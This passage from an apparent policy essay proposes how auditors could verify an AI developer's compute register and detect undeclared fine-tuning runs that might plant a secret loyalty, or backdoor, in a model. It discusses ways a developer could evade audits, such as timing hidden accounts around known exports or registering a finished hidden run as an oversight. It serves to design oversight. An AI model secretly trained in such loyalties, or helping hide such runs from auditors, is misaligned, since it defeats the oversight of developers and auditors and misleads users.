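A financial auditor's percentage threshold for materiality would miss a harmful fine-tuning run, as the earlier comparison with Anthropic's revenue showed. A threshold based on a percentage of the developer's total compute would have the same problem.

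Nuclear inspectors instead use an absolute amount, called a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2026), and this goal is no looser for countries with larger stocks.

A compute auditor could likewise look for the smallest training run that might plant a secret loyalty. By the earlier estimate, that run might take tens of chip-hours, and the number could fall as training methods improve. No reconciliation of a large developer's chip-hours is precise enough to detect a run that small.

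It would make more sense to define materiality by what someone could do with the resource. An undeclared account would be material at any size if it held the weights, if its user could obtain them, or if its output entered the model. A size threshold could apply to everything else. Financial auditors make similar exceptions, such as treating a small payment as material if it turns out to be a bribe.

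Auditors will often be unable to meet the standard this definition sets. To give reasonable assurance that the register is complete, they would need a good chance of finding eight chips that an employee had rented privately for a day. Only the highest assurance level proposed by Brundage and colleagues is meant to detect relatively small hidden runs. Limited assurance is a more realistic goal for completeness, but it still has to raise the reader's confidence noticeably. If a check would only lower the suspected chance of a missing account from 10% to 8.2%, the auditor should say that the conclusion does not cover that kind of account.

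### Two sample conclusions

The first draft claims too much:

> We have verified that the developer has no undeclared compute. Its register is complete and accurate, and no undisclosed training took place. Users can be confident that the model has no secret loyalty.

The evidence from a thorough audit could support something closer to this:

> In our opinion, the register accurately describes, in all material respects, the clusters and accounts it lists for the year to 31 December. Except for the matters below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the register omits a cluster or account on which someone trained the developer's models. We traced payments, logins and recorded copies of the weights. Of the 60 suppliers we wrote to, 57 replied. Two accounts remain unexplained, and the parent company did not let us examine one subsidiary. We expect that our tests would have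 found an unlisted cluster of 1,000 chips in use for a month. They could easily have missed a few chips that an employee rented privately, and our conclusion does not cover such rentals. We did not test the model for a secret loyalty.

The second draft separates accuracy from completeness, as the IAEA does when it separates declared material from all material. The auditor can give a positive opinion on the listed items because it can inspect them. The evidence about omissions is weaker, so the draft words that conclusion negatively and lists the tests performed, which lets readers judge how thoroughly the auditor searched.

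The conclusion also covers a stated year. "Has no undeclared compute" describes only the present, so it could be true even if the developer had used an undeclared rented cluster and already returned it. Naming the subsidiary and the unexplained accounts keeps readers from assuming that the conclusion covers them. If the subsidiary ran most of the group's training, an "except for" conclusion would not be enough, and the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on completeness.

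The sentence about 1,000 chips gives the size of cluster the audit could detect, but a much smaller cluster might still matter. The auditor would have to support that figure with evidence, for instance by showing that a cluster of that size would have appeared in several independent records. Finally, the first draft moves from compute to the model's behaviour, but even a complete register of compute cannot rule out a loyalty that came from poisoned data in a declared run.

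The weakness of the second draft is that customers may take "nothing has come to our attention" to mean that nothing is wrong. South Africa's case suggests stating the audit's limits next to the conclusion, where someone writing a press release is less likely to leave them out.

### Deterrence

An audit that would probably miss a hidden run may still discourage someone from attempting it. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times the expected gain for the attempt to be a loss on average. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for a false statement about a safety framework, is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Fines of that size would do little to deter a company. Dismissal, prosecution or a ban on releasing the model could matter more, especially to the executives and engineers who would have to help hide the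 run.

Exporting account lists at random times makes the exports harder to evade. Suppose a hidden account appears in the developer's cloud organisation for three days and leaves no record afterwards. If the auditor exports the account list on the last day of every month, someone who knows the schedule can avoid all 12 exports in a year. Twelve exports on random days of the year would have about a 9% chance of catching the account. The IAEA uses unannounced inspections, and sometimes inspects several facilities at once so that a country can't move material from one to another between inspections. An auditor could similarly export the lists from every cloud provider at the same time, so that nobody could move an account from one organisation to another between exports.

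The rules should also make it a violation to leave a cluster off the register, whatever ran on it. If the logs are gone, the auditor may never prove that someone trained a model there, but can still prove that the cluster existed. Nuclear safeguards similarly cover even depleted uranium, which hospitals use as shielding, so a country can't excuse an omission by saying that the material was harmless.

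Refusing access needs a penalty too, or a developer with something to hide would refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a procedural violation, and note that nuclear rules can presume it indicates an actual violation. That presumption would be unfair if a supplier was responsible for the refusal and the developer had done what it could to help.

### Honest mistakes

The main objection to penalties is that honest omissions will be common, like most of the 35 accounts the auditor's searches added in the earlier example. If each omission brought a heavy penalty, managers would have a reason not to look for more.

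A period for voluntary correction, like the penalty-free registration suggested earlier for employees, would address much of this. The developer could have, say, 60 days from the start of each audit to add missing accounts. For each one, it would have to preserve the logs, explain who used the account and state whether the weights had ever been there. Disclosing an account after the auditor had asked about it would not count as voluntary.

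Someone could abuse the correction period by finishing a hidden run, then registering the account and claiming the omission was an oversight. The correction should therefore excuse only the late entry, not anything that happened on the account. If the logs are missing, the account should stay on the list of unexplained items. The auditor should first check late entries from people with access to the weights.

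After the deadline, the response could depend on how serious the omission is. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the clusters and partial penalties. A forgotten test account with intact logs might need only a request for clarification. An account that held the model's weights and had its logs wiped would justify going straight to an investigation and pausing the model's release until the investigation was finished.
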